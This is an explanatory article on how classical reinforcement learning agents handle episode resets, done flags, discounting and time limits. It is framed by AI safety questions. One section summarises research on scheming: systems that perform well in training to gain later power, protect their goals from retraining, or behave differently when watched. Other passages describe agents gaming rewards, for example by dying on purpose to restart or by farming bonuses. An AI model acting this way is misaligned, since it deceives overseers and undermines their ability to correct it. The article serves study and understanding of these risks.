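# Episode resets, time limits and the lack of memory between episodes in classical reinforcement learning agents

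## Episodes, resets and what can survive them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the 2010s researchers used it to build agents for Atari video games, chess, Go and robot control. Nearly all of them learned in short runs called episodes, such as one game or one attempt at picking up a block. When an episode ended, the software returned the world to a starting position, usually cleared the agent's working memory, and counted no later reward toward that episode.

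Whether anything in a classical reinforcement learning agent could extend past the end of an episode is partly a question about engineering and partly one about goals. The question interests AI safety researchers because one failure they worry about is a system behaving well during training in order to gain power later, which it would do only if it cared about what happens later.

### A game of Breakout

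In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player scores points for each brick hit and loses a life for each missed ball. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested a single agent design on Breakout and six other Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

At each step the agent receives an image of the screen and picks one of the legal joystick actions. The emulator, a program that imitates the old console, advances the game and sends back a new image and a numerical reward, which here is the change in score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe reinforcement learning problems in general as a loop in which the agent and its environment exchange three signals: the situation, the action and the reward. They define the environment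 as everything outside the agent, including the calculation of reward, even when that happens inside the same body as the agent.

The policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into an action. Mnih and colleagues used a neural network and a simple rule. The network took in the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated the reward to come for each action the agent could take. The rule was to pick the action with the highest estimate, except that during training the agent sometimes moved at random to try things out. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it calculates the estimates from the frames, and training changes them. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, this network had about 680,000 weights.

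Four frames are enough to tell which way the ball is moving, but not much more. An agent that has to remember something for longer can use a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is a working memory that changes at every step, and it is separate from the network's weights. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes an Atari agent of this kind, trained in two ways. One carried the hidden state forward from the first step of an episode to the last. The other began each update at a random point in an episode and reset the hidden state to zero there, but not the weights. Zeroing the hidden state made it harder for the network to learn patterns longer than the stretch of play in the update.

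An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how episodes work in the standard software for Atari research. An episode begins when the software restores the emulator to its initial configuration and ends at a natural stopping point, often the loss of the last life. This restoration, made from outside the agent, is the reset. The return is the sum of rewards that training pushes the agent to increase, usually with later rewards counting for less. In an episodic task, the sum stops when the episode does. Sutton and Barto add that the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. The same full wall of bricks appears whether the agent nearly cleared the last one or lost every ball in the first minute.

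### Four places where something could persist

A reset affects only some of what exists when an episode ends. Information could survive in the environment, in the agent's hidden state, in the stored experience used for training, or in the weights.

Changes to the environment can survive into the next episode if the reset does not undo them. An Atari emulator keeps the state of the game in its memory, registers and timers, and a full reset restores all of it, so nothing the agent did in the game remains. But if a physical robot knocks a block off the table, the block stays on the floor until somebody picks it up. Even when a change persists, the policy receives only the part that shows up in its observations. The agent of Mnih and colleagues received the screen but not the emulator's internal state, so a leftover change in the emulator's memory could have reached the policy only by affecting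 the picture.

The policy reads the hidden state directly at every step. If the software did not reset it at the end of a game, a recurrent agent would start the next game with traces of the last one in working memory. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, notes that the agent will typically reinitialise its own internal state when a new episode starts. It does not have to, because resetting the environment and clearing the agent's memory are separate operations, and nothing in the definition of an episode requires the second. The four-frame agent has very little to clear, and its algorithm starts a new sequence of frames with each game.

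Stored experience survives episode resets by design. Mnih and colleagues recorded what the screen showed at each step of play, what the agent did, what reward followed, and what the screen showed next. They pooled these records from many games in a replay memory, which kept the most recent million frames of a ten-million-frame training run. Only the training algorithm read this memory, drawing random batches of 32 records and using them to change the network's weights. The policy had no access to the records of earlier games, even though the memory held them throughout training. The network's input was four frames of the current game.

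Every action the agent takes depends on the policy's weights, but the network does not receive them as input, so the agent has no way to inspect them. Murphy distinguishes three processes: the changing state of the environment, the changing internal state of the agent, and the parameters of the policy (the weights), which a learning algorithm updates on a slower timescale. The end of an episode usually interrupts the first two, but the learning of the weights continues.

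### The weights always cross the reset

Only the weights have to carry over from one game to the next. If they went back to their starting values after every game, the agent would play the thousandth game as badly as the first. A designer can restore the environment and clear the hidden state between games, and can even do without a replay memory by training on each experience once and then discarding it.

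One game can therefore affect later ones even after a perfect reset. What the agent does in this game determines which experiences are available for training, and the resulting updates change how it plays later. Mnih and colleagues describe how strong this feedback loop can become in agents that learn only from their current behaviour. If the agent currently favours moving left, most of the new training data comes from the left-hand side, until an update tips the preference to the right and the data shifts with it. The current weights in effect determine the data used to train the next weights, and the loop can trap the agent in a poor strategy or make learning break down altogether. The replay memory was partly a remedy for this, since drawing at random from many past games averages over the agent's earlier behaviour. This reduces the influence of any single game but does not remove it.

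An agent's weights can carry a lot from one episode to the next. In the original Atari software, every game started in the same state, and the state and action together determined what came next. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of joystick moves, without learning to respond to the screen. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier method, HyperNEAT, which evolved a separate network for each game. Its networks exploited design flaws in several games after practising repeatedly against the same fixed sequences, with the help of the emulator's reset. It would be a stretch to call this remembering, because the weights held what was learned from many past games but no record of any single game.

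All of this depends on learning being switched on. In the first Atari benchmarks, researchers trained an agent for a fixed period and then tested it over a number of episodes with learning switched off. During such a test the weights still persist across resets, but they don't change, so nothing the agent does in one game affects how it plays the next.

During training, though, an agent's present behaviour always has some effect on its future behaviour, because updates follow from how it plays. An ordinary Breakout agent does not aim for this effect. To use it deliberately, an agent would have to know about it and have a goal that it serves.

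### Scheming and the goal it needs

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the name "scheming" to performing well in training in order to gain power later, either for the system itself or for other AIs. A system needs three things before it can do this. It has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It has to have a beyond-episode goal, which means that it cares about consequences that arrive after the episode is over. And it has to believe that scoring well now will serve that goal, by way of more power for itself or other AIs. ("Episode" is a technical term for him: the span of time over which training directly penalises a model for not optimising, which need not coincide with one game.)

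A goal that extends beyond the current episode can give an agent a reason to protect that goal from retraining. A Breakout agent that understood its whole situation but wanted only as many points as possible in the current game would play well, but it would lose nothing it valued if researchers then switched it off or retrained it. An online essay, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, makes this argument about systems that want reward for its own sake. A system that values reward only in the current episode gains nothing from reaching deployment, so it has no reason to hide its faults to get there. If the Breakout agent instead wanted points in every game it would ever play, its future weights would matter to it because they would determine how it played those games. It might then have reason to behave in whatever way preserved its goal of scoring points.

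*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by considering selection. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever patterns inside a network led to well-rewarded behaviour, so behaviour in training determines which patterns have influence later. On this account, a schemer wants some consequence of being selected. The paper's example is a system that wants paperclips over the long run, wants long-run power as a means to paperclips, and so wants influence once it is in use. Without the long-run concern, the system would not have this reason to seek influence.

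An agent without any beyond-episode goal can still misbehave. Carlsmith allows that it might deceive its overseers to get reward in the current episode, especially if the episode is long. Some researchers also define scheming more loosely. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) cites Carlsmith but calls a system scheming if it behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not. This definition doesn't mention gaining power later, so a system could meet it with goals that last less than an hour. The time horizon of an agent's goals is decisive only under Carlsmith's narrower definition.

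### Remembering, caring and representing

Three questions about an agent like the Breakout player are easy to confuse: whether it remembers earlier episodes, whether training leads it to pursue reward in later ones, and whether it can represent other episodes at all. Answering one tells us very little about the others.

A recurrent agent whose hidden state survives the reset might recall in its second game where the opening ball went in the first, and play better for it. If training counts only the points from the current game, that agent still has no incentive to give up points in one game to score more in a later one. An agent could also have that incentive without remembering earlier games. If training added up reward across resets, it could favour letting the last ball drop when only a few awkward bricks remain, because a new wall would then appear sooner. Even the four-frame agent could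 learn to do this, although it cannot recall the beginning of its current game.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a closely related distinction, between memory length and credit assignment length. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of most recent observations and actions needed to determine what it does next. Credit assignment length is the smallest number of steps after which the total reward from the best action exceeds the total from every worse one. In the paper's Passive T-Maze, an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and has to turn the matching way at the far end. Its memory has to span the whole corridor, up to 1,500 steps in the paper's tests, but the credit assignment length is 1 because each wrong move affects the reward immediately. In a task where the agent must pick up a key early on to open a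 door at the end, a short memory is enough, but the benefit of taking the key doesn't appear in the reward until the last step.

Memory and long-term credit assignment also responded differently to a change of network. Ni and colleagues compared older recurrent networks with transformers, the type behind today's language models. Transformers could carry information across the full 1,500 steps but did not improve long-term credit assignment. This is decent evidence that remembering further back does not by itself make an agent learn from consequences further ahead. However, the evidence comes only from within single episodes, because their definition of credit assignment length stops at an episode's final step. They also judged that Atari games and MuJoCo, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, require little memory or long-term credit assignment.

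The opening screen of Breakout looks the same in the first game as in the thousandth, and nothing in the four frames given to the network shows which game it is or whether another will follow. The training algorithm received a signal when a game ended, but the network never received that signal as input. So an agent that had learned to let the last ball drop might only have a habit triggered by a nearly empty wall, with no internal representation of the next game.

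If an agent has no memory between episodes, it is hard to say how far into the future its goals extend. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within a ten-minute window and getting one that aims to collect as many as possible over all time. He suggests this might happen before the model is aware that other episodes exist. But if an agent has no way to represent a second episode, exactly the same actions serve both goals, and it is hard to see how having one would differ from having the other.

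## What the training objective counts, and where it stops counting

Training a classical agent raises its return, the sum of its rewards. Researchers limited this sum in two ways. They discounted later rewards so that they counted for less, and they set the value of everything after the end of an episode to zero. Both limits shorten the future that training takes into account, but only the second separates one episode from the next.

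### The discounted return

Murphy writes the return as the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The reward for the current step, r₀, counts in full. The next one counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times as much, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching the reward sooner. Only the immediate reward would matter with γ = 0, while with γ = 1 a reward would count the same however late it came. In that second case the sum could be infinite if rewards kept coming forever, which is one reason to discount. Murphy also interprets the discount as a chance of ending, so an agent with γ = 0.99 values the future as if the interaction had a 1% chance of stopping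 at every step.

The return from any step equals the reward for that step plus γ times the return from the next step. Most of the algorithms below depend on this relation.

The sum of rewards for an episode that ends can be written in two ways, which give the same number. One stops adding at the final step. The other keeps the infinite sum and sends the agent into an absorbing state, an imaginary state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly write the infinite sum even for episodes that end, and rely on the absorbing state to make the remaining terms zero.

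The absorbing state is a mathematical convenience, though, and it misdescribes what happens in training. An agent that entered one would stay there forever, receiving no reward, and could never start another episode. In practice, the software "teleports" the agent back to a start state, as White (2017) points out in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*.

### The done flag

Many algorithms learn after every step instead of waiting for a game to end and learning from the total reward. They keep an estimate, V(s), of the return to expect from each state s. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and earns a reward r, the algorithm moves V(s) a little towards a target, r + γV(s′). Correcting one estimate partly with another in this way is called bootstrapping.

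Bootstrapping could go wrong at the end of a game. In Breakout, for example, the next screen the algorithm receives after the last ball drops might show a fresh wall of bricks. That screen has a high estimated value because the agent can win many points from it. If the target included that value, the algorithm would raise its estimate for the position in which the agent lost.

To prevent this, the environment sends one more signal along with the new state and the reward. The signal, usually called "done", is 1 if the game has just ended and 0 otherwise. The target becomes

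r + γ(1 − done)·V(s′)

During play, done is 0 and the target is the same as before. On the last step, done is 1, so the factor 1 − done removes the estimated value of the next state and the target is r alone. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on an algorithm for continuous actions, explains that the agent gets no additional rewards after a terminal state. Murphy leaves the factor out of most equations for brevity but warns that the code needs it.

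Suppose the algorithm values a fresh wall at 4.5 points, and losing the last ball earns nothing. Without the flag, the target for the losing step would be 0.99 × 4.5, or about 4.46, but with the flag it is 0. Each earlier state takes its target from the state after it, all the way back to the opening. Information about later rewards reaches earlier states only through this chain, so the zero at the end keeps all of the next game's points out of their targets.

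Murphy traces this process in a corridor of three squares, with a goal beyond the third square that pays 1 and a discount of 0.9. In the first episode the algorithm learns that stepping from the third square to the goal is worth 1. In the second it learns that stepping from the second square to the third is worth 0.9, and in the third episode that the first step is worth 0.81. No value ever flows from the start of a new episode back to the goal of the old one. If it did, the first square would be worth about 3 instead of 0.81, since reaching the goal would also buy another trip down the corridor. (The best moves would stay the same here. That isn't true in general.)

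The flag is more complicated to use when a time limit stops the game before the player has lost. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a standard library of environments, tells programmers to apply the zero only at true endings and to keep bootstrapping at a time limit. Even then, the target includes the estimated value of continuing the old game from where it stopped, not the opening of the new game.

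### The same cut in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if a high return followed it. The simplest is REINFORCE. In Murphy's version, the program plays one whole episode. Then, for each step, it adds up the discounted rewards from that step to the end of the episode and shifts the weights in proportion to the total. It needs no done flag because the sum ends with the episode. Points from the second game therefore raise the probability of actions in that game, and never of the action that ended the first.

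The total reward from a single game can vary a lot by luck, so later methods replace part of the sum with an estimate. In actor-critic methods, one function (the actor) picks the actions and another (the critic) estimates the expected return. The critic bootstraps, so its training target uses the done flag in the same form given above.

A popular refinement, generalised advantage estimation, needs the cut in two places. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. For each step the method first computes a one-step surprise,

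δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and then adds to it a shrunken copy of the next step's advantage:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

where λ is another number from 0 to 1. The program works backwards through a batch of recorded steps, and one batch may hold the end of one game and the beginning of the next. The new game could therefore leak into the old one either through V(sₜ₊₁) or through Aₜ₊₁. The code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, blocks each route with its own multiplication by zero. The blog pseudo-rnd-thoughts, in *The Value of Autoresetting*, states the rule behind the second zero: advantages from a new episode must not "bleed back" into the old one.

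The last screen of one game and the first screen of the next can be stored as consecutive entries in the computer's memory, so the training code needs an explicit arithmetic step to keep the two games separate.

### A reset as an ordinary transition

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) distinguishes an episodic task, which terminates after finitely many steps, from the learning environment, which is an endless loop of such tasks. In Huang's model, the agent spends one real step in a terminal state, and then a new episode begins, whatever action the agent takes there. Researchers usually leave out this loop and describe an episodic task as if nothing followed the episode.

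White had already proposed a formulation in which the reset is just another transition. It separates the dynamics of the world, meaning which states follow which actions, from the task that a designer lays over them. The discount belongs to the task. It also no longer has to be a single number, because each transition can have its own. The return then multiplies together all the discounts met on the way to a reward:

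G = r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + γ₁γ₂γ₃r₄ + …

Here γ₁ is the discount on the first transition, γ₂ the discount on the second, and so on. If they are all equal, this sum is the ordinary discounted return. If one of them is 0, every later term is multiplied by that zero and vanishes, so an episode can be defined as the transitions between one zero discount and the next.

White illustrates this with a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent starts in s₁, can move left or right, and receives a reward of −1 for every step. Moving right from s₃ completes the task and returns the agent to s₁. The discount is 1 on every transition except that last one, where it is 0.

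For an agent that always moves right, the value of s₃ is −1, because the next step gives a reward of −1 and the zero discount removes every reward after it. The value of s₂ is −2, which is the reward of −1 for the step plus the value of s₃, and the value of s₁ is likewise −3. An absorbing state would give the same values, but this version needs no imaginary state or teleporting. The agent walks around a loop, and its return includes only the rewards from the rest of the current lap.

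If the discount is 0.99 everywhere, including on the step from s₃ back to s₁, every state has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100, however the agent moves, because each step still gives a reward of −1 and the walk never stops. Finishing a lap no longer improves the return, so an agent that moves back and forth between s₁ and s₂ forever does as well as one that goes straight to the end. The states, actions and rewards are the same as before. Getting to the end quickly was the task only because the designer had set the discount to zero at the reset.

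White shows that an older approach, which attached discounts to states instead of transitions, gives wrong values in this chain. If the zero discount belongs to s₁, then stepping left from s₂ into s₁ counts as an ending, just as finishing the task does. For an agent that otherwise moves right, turning back would appear to carry a total penalty of 1, compared with 2 for completing the task. Adding a separate state for the ending fixes the error, and Huang does something close to this, with a discount of 0 in terminal states and 1 in all others. White objects that extra states clutter the model, but they give the same return as transition-based discounts.

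### Hard and soft endings in a taxi

In White's larger example, the cut falls in the middle of a journey. A taxi on a small grid has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, which has none. Turning adds a penalty of 0.05 for a right turn, 0.1 for a left turn and 0.2 for going backwards, and these turning penalties double with the passenger aboard. White computed policies for this task with different discounts on the pickup, leaving the discount at 0.99 elsewhere.

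A discount of 0 at the pickup is a hard termination. The resulting policy minimizes turns on the way to the passenger and ignores which way the taxi will face on arrival. The taxi then has to make turns with larger penalties, and the whole trip scores −8. A small positive discount is a soft termination. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, a tenth of the later penalties still counts, which is enough to change the approach. The taxi makes an extra turn early on, arrives facing a better direction and scores −7.7. Both trips have the same number of moves, so the difference in score comes entirely from the turns.

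A difference of 0.3 is small, but the example separates the point where the environment stops from the point where the objective stops counting reward, which coincide in an Atari game. After the pickup, the same taxi drives on with the passenger aboard and loses reward because of its awkward position. With hard termination, the objective for the first leg leaves out that loss. The designer could have put the termination at another point in the journey or left it out, and the taxi would have driven differently through the same streets.

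A badly placed zero can make an agent short-sighted or, worse, keep it from finishing its task. White also tried attaching the zero to the state of being at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. The taxi collected the passenger, drove one square away, and then went back. Returning to the platform removed all later penalties from the computed return, which was −2.6, better than the return for completing the delivery. The taxi therefore stayed around the platform indefinitely. When every step is penalized, an agent may learn to seek states where the penalties stop counting.

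### How far a discount of 0.99 reaches

Murphy notes that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T behaves as if its expected lifetime were about T steps. Solving for T gives the usual formula for an agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, or about 7 seconds at 15 decisions a second, a common rate for Atari agents.

A reward's weight shrinks gradually with distance and is still 0.37 at the horizon, 100 steps away. After 4,500 decisions, or five minutes of play, it is 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A million points at that distance would be worth less than a trillionth of a point now. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding such a reward to a return of 1 would not change the stored number. Even in White's taxi task, where a constant discount should in theory have led the taxi to the better approach to the passenger, numerical imprecision led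 to worse policies.

Discounting alone does not confine an agent to its current game, because the discount depends only on how many steps away a reward is, not on which game it belongs to. In the middle of a long game, an agent with this discount gives practically no weight to the next game, but it also gives practically no weight to the end of its own. One step before the end, if the reset counts as one more step, the first reward of the next game is two steps away and has a weight of 0.98. The opening of the next game is within the horizon for the last 7 seconds of every game.

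The agent also has some control over how soon the next game starts. A Breakout agent on its last ball can lose within seconds by moving the paddle out of the way, however long the game might otherwise have lasted.

### Dying to restart

An example shows how much can depend on the one number at the reset. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is near the end of a game. If it plays on for 100 more steps, it will earn 3 points on the last step, and then the game will restart. If it dies now, the game will restart at once. A new game yields 5 points within its first 10 steps.

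Three points received 100 steps from now are worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 1.10, now. With a discount of 0 at the reset, rewards after it don't count, so the agent should survive because surviving is worth 1.10 and dying is worth 0.

With a discount of 0.99 at the reset, the agent reaches a fresh start whether it dies now or survives, but dying gets it there sooner. If a fresh start is worth V, dying now is worth 0.99V, because the fresh start comes one step later. Surviving is worth 1.10 plus V discounted over 101 steps, or about 1.10 + 0.36V. Dying is therefore worth more whenever V is above about 1.75, and it is, because the first 5 points of a new game alone are worth at least 5 × 0.99¹⁰, or 4.52.

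| Discount at the reset | Survive for 100 steps | Die now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.99, for any V | 1.10 + 0.36V | 0.99V |
| 0.99, with V = 4.52 | 2.74 | 4.48 |

The preference grows if the agent can repeat this in every game. If it takes the 5 opening points, dies at once and starts again, each round takes 11 steps. A fresh start is then worth about 43, so playing on for 3 more points makes little sense.

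In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) describe this strategy as a reason not to count game points across a reset, because the agent could find a reward near the beginning, get a game over on purpose and repeat the cycle endlessly. They also saw a drawback in setting the future return after a game over to zero, which could make an agent far too cautious. They imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what might be a secret room. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to play back to that point, whereas an episodic agent would lose all future return. They therefore gave one agent two returns, one for game points, which stopped at a game over, and one for a bonus the agent earned by reaching unfamiliar screens, which continued across resets. Because a return is a sum, they could estimate the two parts separately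 and add them.

White's appendix has a more general result about what an agent maximises when the zero is gone. Suppose the same discount applies to every transition, resets included. Let d be the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, r the expected reward for a step from each state, and v the value of each state. Averaging over all the states gives

d·v = d·r + γ d·v

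because after one more step the shares of time are still the same. Rearranging gives d·v = d·r/(1 − γ). The average value is just the average reward per step, multiplied by a constant. Ranked by this average, the best policy is the one that earns the most per step over an endless run of games, whatever the discount. In the example, a round of 5 points in 11 steps earns 0.45 points per step, and the last 100 steps of the old game earn 0.03. Measured this way, a game is worth abandoning once what remains of it pays less per step than starting over would.

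White's argument requires every transition to have the same discount, so it does not apply to an agent whose discount is zero at the reset. If that agent does not discount within the game, the best policy is the one that earns the most reward per game, regardless of how long the game takes or what comes after it.

Because the value of a terminal state is set to zero, training discourages the agent from giving up points in the current game to score more in the next. But if an action helps in the next game without affecting the current score, it doesn't change the return, so the objective neither encourages nor discourages it.

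Removing the zero would not by itself make the objective reward every kind of plan for the future. In Huang's model, the opening position of a new episode does not depend on how the last one went, which is why V is the same in both columns of the table. The agent can only hasten or delay the next game. The formulas also treat the policy as fixed, so they leave out any effect an action might have on the agent's later weights. The remaining incentive is about timing, and in the example it was enough to make dying the better move.

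## How Atari, board-game and robot agents were set up

Nearly all of the best-known agents of the 2010s learned from a return that stopped at the end of an episode, but their designers ended episodes at different points. An episode could end when the agent lost a life, when a game reached checkmate, after a thousand steps of running, or when a person put the block back on the table. This choice determined which consequences of an action counted in training and affected how much of the last attempt remained when the next one began.

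### Atari: four frames and a restart

The agent that Mnih and colleagues tested on Breakout became known as DQN, short for deep Q-network, and a larger version followed in 2015. DQN had no hidden state and used a discount factor of 0.99. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) explain in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that the four frames its network received were spaced four game frames apart. The agent picks an action on every fourth frame and the software repeats that action in between, so the four frames cover about a fifth of a second of play.

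Because the emulator started every game in the same state, DQN's code varied the opening by doing nothing for a random number of frames, from 0 to 30, before the agent took control. That is half a second at most, and from each of those 31 openings the game still went the same way if the agent made the same moves. Machado and colleagues wanted more randomness, so they recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's latest choice and repeats the one before. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde set the chance of a repeat at 25% in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). At that rate, a memorised sequence of moves soon stops matching what is happening in the game.

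Many later Atari agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) goes through OpenAI's code line by line. The agent again saw four frames at a time, had no hidden state and used a discount factor of 0.99. It played eight games in parallel, learned from 128 steps of each, and then resumed the games where it had stopped. When a game ended, the software restarted it immediately. PPO trained on each batch a few times and then discarded it, so it kept no long-term store of experience.

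Some Atari games, such as Breakout, don't start until the player presses the fire button, so OpenAI's code pressed it for the agent after each reset. An ICLR Blog Track post reports that inquiries found nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI who knew where this code came from.

### A lost life as an ending

Breakout gives the player five balls. During training, the 2015 version of DQN treated each lost ball as the end of an episode, but its published scores came from tests that ran until the whole game was over. OpenAI's PPO code did the same.

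The emulator did not reset when the agent lost a life, so the next training episode began with the bricks that the last ball had left. Roderick and colleagues point out that the starting state therefore depended on how well the agent had been playing. This means the episodes were not causally isolated, and the missing bricks were visible on the screen. Training still gave the agent no credit for how the remaining bricks affected the next episode, because the done flag excluded any points from the next ball. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode was one life long, shorter than the full game that most people would call an episode.

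Roderick and colleagues tested this choice by training agents for 50 million steps on Breakout and on Seaquest, a more complex submarine game. In Breakout, the agent trained on single lives improved much faster. The agent trained on whole games reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied far more. In Seaquest, the single-life agent stayed well ahead throughout. They attribute the advantage to terminal states having a value of zero. Nearly all Atari games give only positive rewards, so a terminal state is about the worst possible outcome, and the agent quickly learns to avoid losing a life above all else.

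Setting the value after a lost life to zero makes the agent overestimate how much it loses by dropping a ball when it has others left, and longer training doesn't correct this. Suppose the agent can expect 5 more discounted points while the ball is in play, and 4.5 from the moment the next ball launches. Dropping the ball then loses it about half a point, but training treats the loss as all 5 points, on the first ball as well as the last.

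The error of treating a lost life as the end of an episode does little harm in Breakout, because dropping the ball almost never helps. Roderick and colleagues found it difficult to imagine a game in which losing a life would be the best move. But Machado and colleagues cite earlier work in which the lost-life signal made an agent worse, and they recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They argue that the signal is of doubtful use and that a general agent should need as little information as possible about the particular game. They concede that training on whole games often makes the significance of a lost life hard to learn. That seems the lesser fault for a benchmark, because more training can in principle correct it.

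### Five minutes, thirty minutes or no limit

Atari researchers also capped the length of games. Machado and colleagues used a cap of 5 minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, while most other groups used 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues show that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is six times higher with the 30-minute cap. Several competing algorithms had almost identical published scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out.

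The half-hour cap on episodes also affected claims that agents had become superhuman. Researchers usually scored agents on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was the score of a human tester from the 2015 DQN work. Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median score of about 200%. But the median world record was about 4,400%, and the record holders had played for hours. A capped agent could not match some of those records even if it was skilled enough to play indefinitely.

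Toromanoff and colleagues used the world record instead of a human tester's score as the baseline in 58 games. They scored two agents, Rainbow and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under three time limits.

| Time allowed | Rainbow: games above the record | Rainbow: median score | Rainbow-IQN: games above the record | Rainbow-IQN: median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% |
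| 30 minutes | 1 | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% |
| No limit | 3 | 2.83% | 4 | 3.13% |

Removing the cap added a few superhuman games but barely moved the median. The cap had hidden what agents could do in games they never lost. In most of the others they were nowhere near the record at any time limit, and the claim of superhuman play had rested mainly on a weak human baseline. (These are agents from 2019.)

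The caps existed because some games might otherwise never end. In BattleZone, a bug in the emulator could leave a game stuck for more than 20 hours, with no reward and no game over, whatever buttons the agent pressed. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore stopped a game only after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours in total.

In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level. The agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out, and never got a good score. This resembles dying to restart the game, except that the agent changed level instead. A change of level did not set the return to zero, so the agent could profit from the bonus when it reappeared.

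### Backgammon, chess and Go

Episodes ended more simply for board-game agents, because each episode was one game. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its network estimated the outcome of the game from the board position. After each move, the learning algorithm shifted the estimate for the old position towards the estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, also learned from games against itself. Its network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. Training shifted the second estimate towards the final result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

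Neither program discounted the result, so the opening move received full credit for a win at the end. Discounting was largely unnecessary because the games are short. A chess game usually ends within 40 moves and a game of Go within 150, according to OpenAI's (2018) announcement of a Dota 2 agent.

These agents also received little input beyond the current position. In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, and OpenAI estimates that describing a chess board takes about 70 values and a Go board about 400. Those counts include the little history that the rules require, such as what is needed to apply Go's ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately recreating an earlier position. AlphaZero's network also received the last few positions of the current game. It had no hidden state and no input showing how many games it had played or how they had gone.

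AlphaZero planned ahead explicitly. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and used its network to judge the positions it reached. When a line of play ended the game, the search used the result and stopped, because chess has no position after checkmate. Few classical agents represented the future so clearly, but AlphaZero's search covered only the current game.

Self-play complicates the idea that each game is a fresh start. Every game began from the same position, but the opponent changed. It ran on the agent's current weights or a recent version of them. Those weights depended on earlier games, so earlier games affected both players. Because the opponent is part of the agent's environment, one game could make the next one harder.

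### OpenAI Five and the 45-minute episode

In April 2019 an agent called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent worked. An episode was one game, which ended when either side lost its main building. The agent acted on every fourth frame, or every 0.133 seconds, so an average game of 45 minutes took about 20,000 steps.

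In OpenAI Five, five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes. The network was built around an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with a separate hidden state for each hero. At every step it received about 16,000 values, such as the positions and health of the visible units. One of these values was the time since the game began, which the Atari agents did not receive. The published list of inputs includes nothing about earlier games.

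#### How far ahead the objective looked

Berner and colleagues state the agent's horizon in seconds of game time:

H = T/(1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993 this gives about 180 seconds, the base value for their experiments. OpenAI Five itself started with a horizon of 60 seconds and ended with one of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. That was a big change from earlier practice. OpenAI compared agents by the time it takes for a reward's weight to fall by half, and the figures were 0.5 seconds for the longest horizon in the original PPO paper, 4.4 seconds for Rainbow, and between 46 seconds and five minutes for OpenAI Five as of June 2018.

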